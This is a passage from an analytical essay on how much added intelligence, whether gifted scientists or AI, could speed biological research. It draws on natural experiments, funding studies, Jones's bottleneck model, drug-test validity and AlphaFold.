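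Statisticians have developed ways to choose a small set of experiments that covers many such combinations. Lendrem describes a similar exercise at a company, where five groups of its best scientists reached five different wrong answers and could not agree on whether raising a given setting helped or hurt. After learning to plan their experiments statistically, all five groups reached almost the same good solution. This anecdote comes from someone who teaches the method and was published by a company that sells software for it, so the improvement may be unusually large. It still suggests that training can remove some of the differences in performance that observers would attribute to talent.

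*Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (2025) describes a chemistry game from Abigail Doyle's laboratory. Players searched 1,728 combinations of solvent, temperature and other settings for the one with the highest yield. They could run five experiments per simulated workday for 20 days, enough to test about 6% of the combinations. Doyle's team compared expert players with a program that uses Bayesian optimization. After each round, the program estimates the yield of every untested combination and the uncertainty of each estimate, then picks experiments that look promising or would most improve its estimates. On average, the program needed fewer experiments than the experts, and its results were more consistent.

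Neither game can show whether intelligence drives discovery, because the researchers did not compare the players' results with their IQs. Luck also affects each attempt, and a scientist would have to play many different games before a high score was good evidence of skill. The games show that experienced scientists can search inefficiently even when experiments are free and instant, so better methods could speed up some research even if the researchers were no more talented.

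Optimizing a reaction is also a narrow part of research. The players knew what they were trying to make, which settings they could change, and that a good solution existed. The biologists who could have invented PCR around 1979 had the primers and the enzyme, but they did not know there was a reaction to optimize.

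## Natural experiments: when talent or money moves

Scientists who score well on tests or publish a great deal often have better laboratories too, so it is hard to tell how much their ability contributes. Economists have tried to isolate that contribution with natural experiments, in which an event such as a fatal heart attack or a mass expulsion suddenly removes able scientists from a field, or adds them to it, for reasons unrelated to how the research is going. The economists measure how output changes afterward, then subtract the change over the same years among similar scientists unaffected by the event.

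### When a leading biologist dies

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, started with 10,349 leading American life scientists, about 5% of the profession, chosen for their citations, patents, grants or honors. They found 112 who had died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 57. These stars had each written papers with about 47 other medical school professors. The economists matched nearly all of the 5,267 collaborators to scientists of similar age and record whose own star collaborators had not died.

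After a star's death, the collaborators' output, measured in papers with more weight given to those in highly cited journals, fell by about 8% compared with that of the scientists they were paired with. Excluding papers written with the star, the fall was about 5%. The gap became clear three or four years after the death, and the collaborators did not recover, which makes grief an unlikely explanation.

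The collaborators seem to have lost mainly a source of ideas. On average they had written only about three papers with the star, the last of them nine years earlier, so few can have had an unfinished joint project. Those at the star's own institution did no worse than those elsewhere, and Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that it mattered whether the star had sat on the panels that award federal grants. But the quarter of collaborators whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 17% of their output, compared with 6.5% for the rest.

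A 5% fall across 47 people is like losing about two and a half average collaborators, in addition to the star. This supports Amodei, because it suggests that an exceptional biologist contributes more than their own papers. But the collaborators kept up about 95% of their independent work without the star. The study also leaves out everyone who had never written a paper with the star, some of whom might have gained.

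### Who moves into a star's field

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied those other scientists by tracking the narrow subfields of 452 stars who died between 1975 and 2003, about half of them after a long illness.

To define a subfield, they took a paper from the star's laboratory and collected the articles that PubMed, the biomedical database, lists as related to it. PubMed finds these by comparing titles, summaries and subject keywords, not authors or citations. It lists 72 articles related to a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz. The economists compared the 452 stars' 3,076 subfields with 31,142 subfields around similar papers by stars who were still alive.

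After the death, the star's collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Total output, excluding the star's own papers, rose by about 5%, which could be chance. The drop among collaborators is much larger than in the 2010 study, probably because this figure counts only papers in the star's subfield. Some collaborators will have continued to work on other topics.

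The growth came almost entirely from papers that other scientists went on to cite heavily.

| Later citations, compared with all papers from that year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Top 25% to top 5% | +13% |
| Top 5% to top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows are too small to distinguish from zero. The growth came mostly from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer research and tended not to build on the star's work.

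It is less clear why outsiders had stayed away while the star was alive. Few stars were in a position to keep them out, since only three of the 452 sat on a federal grant panel in the five years before their deaths, and only three edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that outsiders did not want to challenge someone so eminent. Consistent with this, outsiders' papers rose by 13% after the deaths of the more cited half of the stars, but by only 4% after the deaths of the rest. Entry also seemed weaker where the star's collaborators held more of the subfield's funding, although that difference could be due to chance.

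The two studies are compatible because a star can help collaborators while deterring everyone else. Outsiders published about 3.3 papers a year in an average subfield, so an 8.6% rise is about 0.3 papers, or about two a year across the average star's seven or so subfields. Collaborators published about 0.6 fewer in the same subfields, which leaves a net gain of about 1.4. The star had published about four papers a year over a whole career. By this rough count, other people replaced about a third of the missing papers, so the star's net contribution to those subfields was about two-thirds of what the star's own record suggests. That share was probably smaller still if highly cited papers count for more.

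The net loss to biology as a whole may have been larger. The outsiders did not publish more in total, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere, and nobody has measured the value of that work. Graff Zivin said in an interview for Inverse's *The Death of a Famous Scientist Breathes New Life Into Their Field*, "We are NOT saying that stars are bad for science."

Most of these stars also died after doing the work that made them famous. If Sanger had died in 1980, at 62, biologists would still have had both of his sequencing methods, and such a study would have measured only the loss of whatever he did next. Late-career deaths are therefore weak evidence of what biology would lose if a gifted person never entered it. They do suggest that some fields already have more capable people nearby than their publication records show. Adding another gifted biologist to such a field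 may achieve little if that person is also reluctant to compete with its leader.

### Departments that lost people or buildings

Expulsions remove scientists at every stage of their careers. In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered German universities to dismiss Jewish staff and some political opponents. Allied bombing then destroyed parts of many university buildings during the Second World War. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used both events to compare how losing staff and losing space affected departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics.

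Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower in the long run. On a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a department from the middle to about the 42nd percentile. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. Waldinger added in a summary for an LSE blog that losing star scientists was especially damaging.

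Waldinger's comparison doesn't settle whether talent matters more than resources, because it uses equal percentages of staff and buildings, which can have very different costs. Replacing a tenth of a chemistry department's professors might cost much more than repairing a tenth of its building, or much less. Buildings are also a poor proxy for everything else a laboratory needs. Waldinger doubts how far the result applies to current policy, because research now relies much more on expensive equipment. A biologist who loses a sequencing machine or a colony of mice may have to stop work, unlike a mathematician in 1944, who could work at home.

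A department's loss can also overstate the loss to science, because many of the dismissed scientists carried on abroad, where their work counted for another university. Waldinger's related research traced the lasting decline of the damaged departments to the weaker scientists they hired later. He found no sign that losing able colleagues made the scientists who stayed less productive. This agrees with the finding on American biologists, for whom sharing an institution with the star made no difference. If good departments stay good mainly by attracting good people, much of the decline in the damaged departments after 1933 may have been matched by gains in other departments.

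### Fields that gained people

Many of the dismissed scientists went to the United States. *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) examines whether their arrival made American chemists more inventive. Of the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of those later worked in the United States.

The economists defined fields by the US patent office's classes of inventions. They compared 60 classes that contained at least one patent by an émigré with 106 that contained patents by other German chemists but none by émigrés. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% more in the émigrés' classes. Because émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, the economists repeated the analysis using only the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, and found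 an increase of 71%.

The growth came from inventors new to these fields, while those already there did not become more productive. Most of the new inventors had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Moser and colleagues take this as a sign that the émigrés increased invention overall rather than just drawing people from one kind of chemistry to another. Some of the newcomers could still have come from other industries or from unpatented research.

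The 31% is surprisingly large. The data contain about 1.4 million patents over 51 years, or about 160 a year in an average class. If the émigrés' classes were typical, a 31% rise would mean about 50 more patents a year in each class, and about 3,000 a year across all their classes. That is more than 100 a year for each émigré, while the émigrés' own patents never totaled much more than about ten a year. Twenty-six professors probably did not cause all of this growth. Younger German chemists who had not yet become professors also came to America and worked in the same fields. The estimate also shrank noticeably when the economists allowed for trends that had begun before 1933. The study is good evidence that skilled arrivals can expand a field, but the size of the effect per person is very uncertain.

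Discrimination also wasted some of the talent. The chemical company DuPont turned down Carl Neuberg, one of the founders of biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. American universities were more willing to hire biochemists than organic chemists, which is one reason to think biology gained too, though patents measure that gain poorly.

Penicillin is the best-known example of a refugee's contribution to biology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but he and others failed to purify the substance responsible. Ernst Chain, a biochemist who had left Berlin in 1933, worked on the problem at Oxford with Howard Florey, and their group showed in 1940 that penicillin cured infected mice. The problem had been public for a decade, which fits Amodei's idea of an avoidable delay that a talented researcher can end. But Chain also needed Florey's laboratory and the practical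 skill of Norman Heatley, who worked out how to extract the drug. The example is also a selected one, since people remember this refugee's project because it succeeded.

Many Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared the fields these émigrés worked in with other fields of American mathematics. According to Moser and colleagues' summary of the results, American mathematicians published less after the newcomers arrived, possibly because both groups competed for journal space and other resources whose supply was fixed in the short run. University posts would be one such resource.

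The results for mathematics and chemistry differ less than they seem to. Borjas and Doran looked at mathematicians who were already in the field, and people already in chemistry did not benefit either. But chemistry had room for new people, since companies could hire more inventors if their work paid for itself. Pure mathematicians depend much more on universities, which have a limited number of jobs.

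When the number of jobs is fixed, adding talent raises output by less than the newcomers produce. Suppose ten newcomers who each write three papers a year replace ten people who would each have written one. The newcomers write 30 papers a year, but the field gains only 20. If the people they replaced were nearly as productive, the gain would be close to zero, even if the newcomers published a lot.

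Academic biology is probably closer to mathematics in this respect, at least over a few years. Its laboratories depend heavily on public grants, and legislatures do not automatically increase the budget when better researchers apply. Biotechnology companies are closer to the chemical industry of the 1930s, because investors can add money when they see promising work. Returns to intelligence, with money and equipment held fixed, may therefore be quite low in a university department even where society would gain a great deal by paying for more biologists.

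### The same kind of scientist on better terms

If money is scarce, it also matters how funders hand it out. In 1980 Mario Capecchi, at the University of Utah, applied for a grant for three projects from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought the new DNA would almost never find its matching sequence. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The technique let biologists make mice that lack a chosen gene, and Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

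Capecchi could have lost his funding if the experiments had failed. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) asked whether biologists do more ambitious work when funders remove that risk, comparing NIH grants with appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. A typical NIH grant at the time lasted three to five years and paid for a specified project. The institute appointed people for about five years, let them change direction, and rarely dropped anyone at the first review. It gave those it did drop two more years of funding while they looked for other support.

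The study followed 73 investigators whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. It compared them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes for young biologists and relied mainly on NIH funding. Even before their appointment, the Hughes investigators had published more than twice as many papers among the most-cited 1% as the prize winners. To make the groups more alike, the economists removed scientists with no good counterpart and gave more weight to prize winners with strong records, then compared how each group's output changed.

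The Howard Hughes appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, papers in the most-cited 5% by 55%, and papers in the most-cited 1% by 97%. The investigators also published about a third more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before, which suggests they took more risks. Their papers used newer keywords and overlapped less with their own earlier work. The two groups performed similarly for about three years, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. A scientist on a three-year grant would have had to apply for renewal before most of the benefit appeared.

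These figures are probably too high, as Nintil also suspects. Simply comparing each group before and after, without the weighting, gives a 44% increase for the most-cited 1%, less than half the main estimate. The institute's panels also had years of work to judge and may have picked people who were about to do something ambitious anyway. The rise in failures is some evidence against this, because a panel that merely picked future winners should not also pick people who fail more often. Prestige probably explains little of the increase, since a separate study found that an appointment alone attracted few extra citations.

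Money is harder to rule out as an explanation. Howard Hughes investigators had generous budgets, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that these investigators published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH grants, so it is uncertain how much of the gain came from flexible terms and how much from larger budgets. Either way, biologists of roughly similar ability produced considerably more highly cited work under better conditions. Even a gain of 44% would mean that biology underuses some of the talent it already has, and that funders could speed up discovery somewhat without finding more talented people.

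The NIH probably could not do this for everyone. The institute selects only exceptionally promising scientists and asks eminent researchers to spend a lot of time on their reviews. Azoulay and colleagues warn that this feedback might get worse if the program grew much larger. Less successful scientists might also use the freedom less well.

### Backing a few or backing many

The Howard Hughes results seem to support giving a lot of money to a few outstanding people, but other evidence suggests that extra money often produces little additional research. In the Dutch grant competition, the extra funding did not clearly lead applicants who narrowly won to publish more papers. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren made a similar comparison for NIH grants in 2007 and, as Azoulay and colleagues report, found that funding increased citations only slightly, often by an amount indistinguishable from zero.

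Concentrated funding might also discourage other people from entering a field. In the 2019 study of star deaths, outsiders published 18% more in a star's subfield after the star died if the star had been in the better-funded half, but only about 1% more otherwise. Well-funded stars may have been more eminent or worked in more active fields, so the money itself may not have kept people away.

A simple model helps to show when concentration makes sense. Suppose a scientist with funding m produces

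output = k × mᵉ

where k is the scientist's ability and e, between zero and one, measures how strongly output responds to money. A funder can give ten units to a star with ability k or one unit each to ten ordinary scientists whose ability is 1. The star produces k × 10ᵉ and the others produce 10 in total, so backing the star is better only if k is greater than 10¹⁻ᵉ.

| Response of output to money (e) | How many times as able the star must be |
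|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 |

Spreading money widely could therefore be right for most research but wrong for breakthroughs. In ordinary citations, the top 1% of physicists in the Q model had a 2.9-fold advantage per paper, and at that ratio ten small grants do better than one large one if e is 0.5 or less. For extremely rare hits, their advantage was nearly 70-fold, and if k is 70, funding the star does better at any value of e.

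If some of that 70-fold advantage comes from money or position, a funder who concentrates grants partly creates the track record that seems to justify them. The model also leaves out fixed costs. If ten laboratories each receive a tenth of the price of a microscope, none can buy one alone, though they could share one.

Funders also have to recognize the star in advance. They can do this fairly well once a researcher has a strong record. But a committee ranking microbiologists by reputation in the late 1990s would probably have passed over Mojica, even though a very small grant could have paid for a second person to help him study the CRISPR repeats.

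## Economic models of research with bottlenecks

Biologists need time for experiments as well as talent and money. Waiting for experiments can become a bottleneck, a part of research that limits the speed of the whole however fast the other parts become. The economist Benjamin Jones has worked out how much bottlenecks reduce the benefit of adding intelligence.

### Jones's model

Jones divides research into many tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analyzing the data. Machines do some tasks and people do the rest. "Machines" covers microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The rate of progress is

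progress = ζ × Zᵠ × A, where A = (average of rᶿ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Z is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as survival from a type of cancer. ζ is a constant, and φ determines whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. r is the output of each task, and A combines these outputs into one figure. θ determines how much the weakest tasks hold back the rest.

Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI raises the output of one of them to 100.

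| θ | Type of average | Combined output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50.5 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 10 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.98 |
| −∞ | Weakest task only | 1 |

Jones mostly uses θ = −1, which limits the combined output to at most 2 even if AI does its task infinitely well. Shockley's model of scientific productivity has no such limit because it multiplies eight abilities together, so doubling any one of them always doubles the output.

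In Jones's model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between machines and people to maximize progress. The return to a small improvement in the machines then equals their share of spending. Jones puts that share at about one-third, because wages make up roughly two-thirds of research spending in American and international statistics. Making every machine 1% better would therefore speed up progress by about a third of 1%.

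For a large improvement, in which machines become λ times as productive at everything they already do, the result for θ = −1 is

speed-up = 1 / [1 − s(1 − 1/√λ)]²

where s is the machines' share of spending. If s is one third, a tenfold improvement speeds up progress about 1.7-fold, a hundredfold improvement about 2.0-fold and an unlimited one 2.25-fold. The 2.25 is 1.5 × 1.5. Progress rises by half because machine tasks no longer hold anything up, and by half again because the laboratory can spend its machine budget on the tasks people do. If the laboratory could not move the money, only the first gain would remain. That 1.5-fold figure is closer to the returns to intelligence in the strict sense, with money and equipment held fixed.

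AI can't do the work of a centrifuge or a building. If it became infinitely good at only half of the current machine tasks, the ceiling would fall from 2.25 to 1.44. But Jones calculates that if a country's productivity growth rose 1.44-fold, from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, its living standards would rise about 50-fold in 150 years, instead of about 15-fold.

### When AI takes over human tasks

The maximum speed-up rises much faster if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. If people keep a fraction ρ of their current tasks and machines do everything else infinitely well, the speed-up is 1/(⅔ρ)². That is 4-fold if AI takes over a quarter of human tasks and 225-fold if it takes over 90%.

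In Jones's model, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about 53% of human tasks, even if its ability at those tasks is unlimited. If AI took over 60%, machines would need to be about 100 times as productive as today's to reach the same speed-up; at 80%, they would need to be only about ten times as productive. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them.

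However, these ceilings assume that microscopes, mouse colonies and chemicals also become infinitely productive. The table uses Jones's formula to show what happens if some or all of them stay as they are.

| Human tasks AI takes over | Speed-up if all current machine tasks become unlimited | If half of them do | If none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 | 1.44 | 1 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
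| 75% | 36 | 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 | 6.3 |
| 100% | No limit | 36 | 9 |

Amodei expects AI to do a biologist's whole job, which corresponds to the bottom row. Even if equipment stayed the same, research would speed up ninefold, close to his figure. But this would require AI to do every human task at almost no cost, including handling animals and fixing broken instruments. If people kept a quarter of the tasks, the speed-up would fall to fourfold. A larger budget would raise all these figures in proportion.

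### Where the estimate of θ comes from

Jones takes θ = −1 mainly from his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They used 24 million papers and 3.9 million patents to examine how well authors' individual citation records predict the citations of their joint work. If one author's papers typically receive 10 citations and a co-author's receive 40, the arithmetic mean is 25 and the harmonic mean is 16. Apart from a general advantage of working in teams, joint work in the median field received about as many citations as the harmonic mean would predict, so the less-cited author mattered more. Ahmadpoor and Jones found θ below zero in all of the hundreds of fields they studied.

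Jones applies the study's result to combining people with machines, but the study is about combining people, and a slow machine may not limit a project in the same way as a weak co-author. A famous scientist might also give less important projects to junior colleagues, which would make those colleagues look like the cause of the lower citations.

Jones has other reasons to think that θ is low. He estimates that inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, but his computer does it in a minute, and economics has not sped up to match. That is good evidence that bottlenecks exist, but it doesn't show how strong they are. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over only about 30% of human tasks if θ is −½, but about 68% if θ is −2. Jones suggests running experiments to estimate θ separately for each field, by varying the effort put into each task and measuring the effect on the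 result.

### Whether intelligence can remove bottlenecks

Amodei has a strong reply to Jones, whose figures describe the moment after AI improves, with the list of tasks unchanged. Over time, intelligence could produce tools that get around the slow tasks, as Amodei expects. Biology would then move from the right-hand columns of the table toward the left.

The reply depends heavily on when the new tools arrive, because biologists would have to develop them using today's slow experiments. Suppose AI speeds up research 2.25-fold at first, and tenfold once the tools exist. If the tools would have taken ten years to develop at the old pace, they arrive after about 4.4 years, and the first decade brings about 66 years' worth of progress. If they would have taken 20 years, they arrive after almost nine, and the first decade brings only about 31 years' worth. Amodei's prediction of 50 to 100 years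 of progress in 5 to 10 could therefore be right only in the first case.

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists enormous improvements in the tools for finding drugs. In the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold. DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s, and the labor needed to work out a protein's structure with X-rays fell more than 1,000-fold over fifty years. Yet the number of new drugs per billion dollars of industry research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, so that a new drug cost nearly 100 times as much to develop by the end of that period.

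New drugs are an imperfect measure of biological progress. Each has to improve on the older drugs for the same disease, and regulators have become stricter. The trend also partly reversed from about 2012, when approvals began to rise. Scannell and Bosley think this is because researchers can now identify subtypes of cancer and rare genetic diseases precisely enough to choose suitable laboratory tests for them. If so, better tools did ease a bottleneck, as Amodei would expect, but not until about 35 years after Sanger published his method for sequencing DNA.

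Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found a similar decline in other fields in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Keeping up the regular doubling of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. For cancer and heart disease, they compared the years of life saved by medical progress with the number of papers and clinical trials, and found that the return on research had also fallen.

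Jones cites this work as evidence that φ is below 1 for economic growth and for computer chips, which would mean that a sudden improvement in AI raises percentage growth more at first than later. If φ were −2, for example, then once Z had risen by 26%, the same research effort would produce half as much percentage growth. But Amodei's claim is about the number of discoveries per year, which would fall only if φ were below zero. The drug figures are stronger evidence against his claim than the economic growth figures, because the number of drugs per dollar fell in absolute terms.

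In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones of Stanford (a different Jones) and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. The benefit of automating a task therefore keeps growing, which supports Amodei's reply, but at three points a year the machines' advantage takes about 24 years to double. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that the same work puts output only 4% higher by 2040, and thinks economists and AI researchers disagree largely because economists take bottlenecks more seriously. AI is improving much faster than most machines have, so the historical rate may be too pessimistic for tasks that AI can do. It is a better guide to how quickly incubators and microscopes will improve.

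### Slow experiments and complicated cells

McCarty's reply to Amodei shows what the slow tasks in biology are like. Inserting new DNA into cells can take a week, partly because the DNA is multiplied inside *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes at best. Another bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, divides every 9.4 minutes. McCarty estimates that making *E. coli* divide twice as fast, or avoiding living cells altogether, would save a day or two. A seven-day job would still take five or six days because the other steps would be no faster.

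Prices also limit how many ideas biologists can test. Sequencing a human genome cost $100 million in 2001 and $700 in 2021. The cost of making DNA fell too, from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but McCarty reports that it stopped falling around 2020. AI can propose thousands of designs for a protein of 1,000 amino acids in a day, but testing each one requires buying 3,000 letters of DNA, which costs hundreds of dollars.

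Some delays come from problems that nobody would think to look for. Sam Rodriques, a biologist whom McCarty quotes, had a project that kept failing. After six months his laboratory discovered that a chemical from a rubber gasket was leaking into the cell cultures and interfering with an enzyme. Rodriques thinks a robot would need to be able to pick up a dish and notice an oily film before it could replace people in such work. In Jones's terms, these are human tasks that AI would have to take over before the ceiling could rise much.

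Cells are also hard to predict. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, but biologists still don't know what hundreds of its roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes do. When researchers deleted the important gene *Akt1* from mice, about 40% died soon after birth and the others appeared normal, probably because related proteins performed some of its functions. Most instruments measure one kind of molecule at a single moment, so they miss how cells respond and compensate over time.

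McCarty hopes a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace many real experiments, will eventually solve both problems. Biologists would need much better measurements to build one. He thinks they could remove these bottlenecks without AI, though probably more slowly.

### Tests that predict patients' responses poorly

Fast experiments are of little use if they give wrong answers, and Scannell and Bosley argue that wrong answers may be the main constraint on drug research. Their model gives each candidate drug two scores, one from a laboratory test and one for how well it would work in patients. The correlation between these scores is the test's predictive validity. Researchers develop only the candidates with the highest test scores, so testing more candidates lets them be more selective.

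Suppose that 1% of candidates would work, and that candidates' test scores and true quality both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.4 between them. If researchers pick the best-scoring candidate in every 1,000, about 14% of their picks will work. Testing ten times as many candidates and picking the best in every 10,000 raises that to about 21%. Keeping to 1 in 1,000 but using a test with a correlation of 0.5 raises it from 14% to about 23%.

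Across much of the range Scannell and Bosley examined, raising a test's correlation by 0.1 helped more than testing ten times as many candidates, although many drug researchers would regard such a difference as too small to notice. Adding more mediocre tests doesn't make up for the lack of a good one. In one example, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 needs 14 candidates for every success, while three tests in a row with correlations of 0.6 need 70.

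This could explain why enormous improvements in tools did so little for drug development. Scannell and Bosley suspect that good tests tend to fall out of use because they lead to effective treatments, and researchers then move on to diseases with worse tests. Early drug researchers tested few compounds, but they often tried them directly on patients, which made the results highly relevant. The idea is plausible, but nobody has measured how the average validity of tests has changed. For animal tests, the review *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited studies translated into randomized human trials.

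Whether intelligence would help depends on how researchers use it. An AI system that proposes ten times as many drugs has much the same effect as testing ten times as many, which achieves little when the test is poor. Better judgment about which tests to trust could be far more valuable. Scannell and Bosley think experienced scientists often already have a sense of which tests these are but choose cheaper, faster or more fashionable ones. Researchers also struggle to check a test without knowing how a range of drugs performed in people, and that information barely exists for a disease with no effective treatment.

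### Clinical trials

Mahajan argues in *AI After Drug Development* that drug developers rarely lack interesting ideas, and that the bigger problem is the enormous cost of testing each one. About 95% of cancer drugs fail. Mahajan works at Noetik, a company that uses AI to predict which patients will respond to a cancer drug, and hopes these predictions can reduce the failure rate to 70%. That would raise the success rate from 5% to 30%, so the same number of trials would produce six times as many successful drugs.

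If Mahajan is right, trials are partly a prediction problem, and the returns to intelligence could be high. Mahajan concedes that this approach has not clearly worked yet. The main obstacle is a lack of data from people. Companies running trials have usually measured only one or two features of each tumor sample and may then have thrown the sample away. Artera AI did obtain enough old samples from prostate cancer trials to train a model that predicts who will benefit from a hormone treatment, and US regulators approved the model.

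Time is harder to save. The trials behind recent Alzheimer's drugs took about 18 months per patient. Mahajan says Alzheimer's trials can take decades to reach their main result, which is true of some prevention trials. AI might find an early sign in patients' data that predicts the final outcome, but researchers would still have to follow some patients to the end to confirm that the sign is reliable.

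Clinical trials are a bottleneck for treatments, but research tools such as DNA sequencing and optogenetics spread through laboratories without trials. Jones adds that bottlenecks apply again to health as a whole, because people depend on many organs, and a patient who survives cancer may still die of heart disease.

### Data that steer scientists to the same targets

More data can narrow the range of projects scientists explore. People have more than 19,000 protein-coding genes, and approved drugs target fewer than 10% of them. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) explains part of this neglect with a model in which scientists choose projects in two rounds. Everyone sees the first round's results before choosing again, and anyone can copy a successful project.

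Suppose there are five scientists and five projects. Each project has a 10% chance of being worth 12 points, a 20% chance of being worth 4 and a 70% chance of being worth nothing. With no other information, the scientists each try a different project in the first round and all choose the best one in the second. They average about 8.6 points each over the two rounds and have a 41% chance of finding a project worth 12. Now suppose they learn at the start that one project is worth 4. For each of them, choosing it twice is better than trying an unknown project first, so they all get 8 points and nobody finds a better project.

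Volunteers in an online experiment behaved much like this. Revealing a medium-value project reduced their payoffs by 5% and their chance of finding the best project by 56%. Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked at genetic research on 3,864 diseases. Diseases for which scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a major breakthrough afterward than diseases with only poor early leads. The delay averaged 2.8 years, compared with a typical wait of about 20 years.

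Diseases with moderately promising genes may differ from others in ways that affect later progress. To account for this, the economists used the fact that scientists tend to study a human gene earlier if mice have the same gene, because the experiments are cheaper. For some diseases, this happened to lead scientists to moderately promising genes first, and the result still held. However, "breakthrough" here means strong evidence linking a gene to a disease, which is a much smaller achievement than inventing CRISPR.

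Greater intelligence alone would not solve this problem, since the scientists in the model are already perfectly rational. They avoid risky projects because they would bear the risk themselves while everyone shared the benefit. A company running thousands of AI researchers could assign them to different genes. So far, though, individual scientists using AI seem to be converging on fewer topics. cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* describes a study in which scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics under study shrank by nearly 5%. Adopters may have published more because they were already unusually productive, but that would not explain why the range of topics shrank.

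### The burden of knowledge

Biologists also have more to learn than they used to. In 2009 Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge. As a field accumulates results, newcomers have to study longer or specialize more narrowly before they can add anything. Jones found that later American inventors were older when they obtained their first patent, worked in narrower areas and relied more on teams than earlier inventors had.

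Specialization makes it harder to notice connections between fields, which Amodei considers an important source of new discoveries. Few biologists have time to train in two fields, as Boyden did. Ryan Hill and colleagues, including Jones, reported in 2025 that the further scientists move from their earlier topics, the less impact their new work tends to have.

Recruiting more people does little to ease this bottleneck, because each recruit needs the same years of study and usually ends up in a similarly narrow specialty. Jones thinks AI may have an essential advantage here, since one system can draw on the literature of many fields at once. Among biology's bottlenecks, this is where AI seems most likely to do what an equal number of gifted people could not.

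## AI systems as a test of adding intelligence

AI systems have made some kinds of thinking in biology abundant. A laboratory can now run a thousand sessions of a capable model in a day, which comes closer to Amodei's thought experiment than any hiring boom or wave of refugees did. The test is rough because AI companies report many of the results themselves and choose which ones to report. New systems also tend to come with extra computing power, data or robots, so intelligence is seldom the only thing that changes.

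### AlphaFold

A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, and biologists had tried for about fifty years to predict it from the amino acid sequence. Since 1994 a contest called CASP had tested their programs on proteins whose structures experimenters had solved but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI company DeepMind, reached a median score of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of an experiment and far ahead of every other entry.

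AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, where laboratories had been depositing protein structures since 1971. By 2020 the archive held about 170,000. Determining them again would cost about $17 billion, at a commonly quoted average of $100,000 each. AlphaFold also compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve, so the comparison gives clues about which parts of the chain are close together. The paper describing the method had 34 authors, far fewer than the thousands of people who had produced the structures.

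Every team in the contest could use the same archive of protein structures, and many of DeepMind's rivals were very good. DeepMind had more engineers and computing than most universities, but its much higher score is still strong evidence that ingenuity mattered once the data existed. An academic group led by David Baker came close to DeepMind's accuracy about seven months later, after DeepMind had publicly outlined its method. Without that outline, the group would probably have taken longer, perhaps a few years. DeepMind's team of 34 would almost certainly have failed in the mid-1990s, when the archive held only a few thousand structures.

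DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) notes that drug researchers who used to wait months for a structure can now get one in minutes. It cites a 2025 study in which researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures than comparable colleagues. Papers linked to AlphaFold were also about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles.

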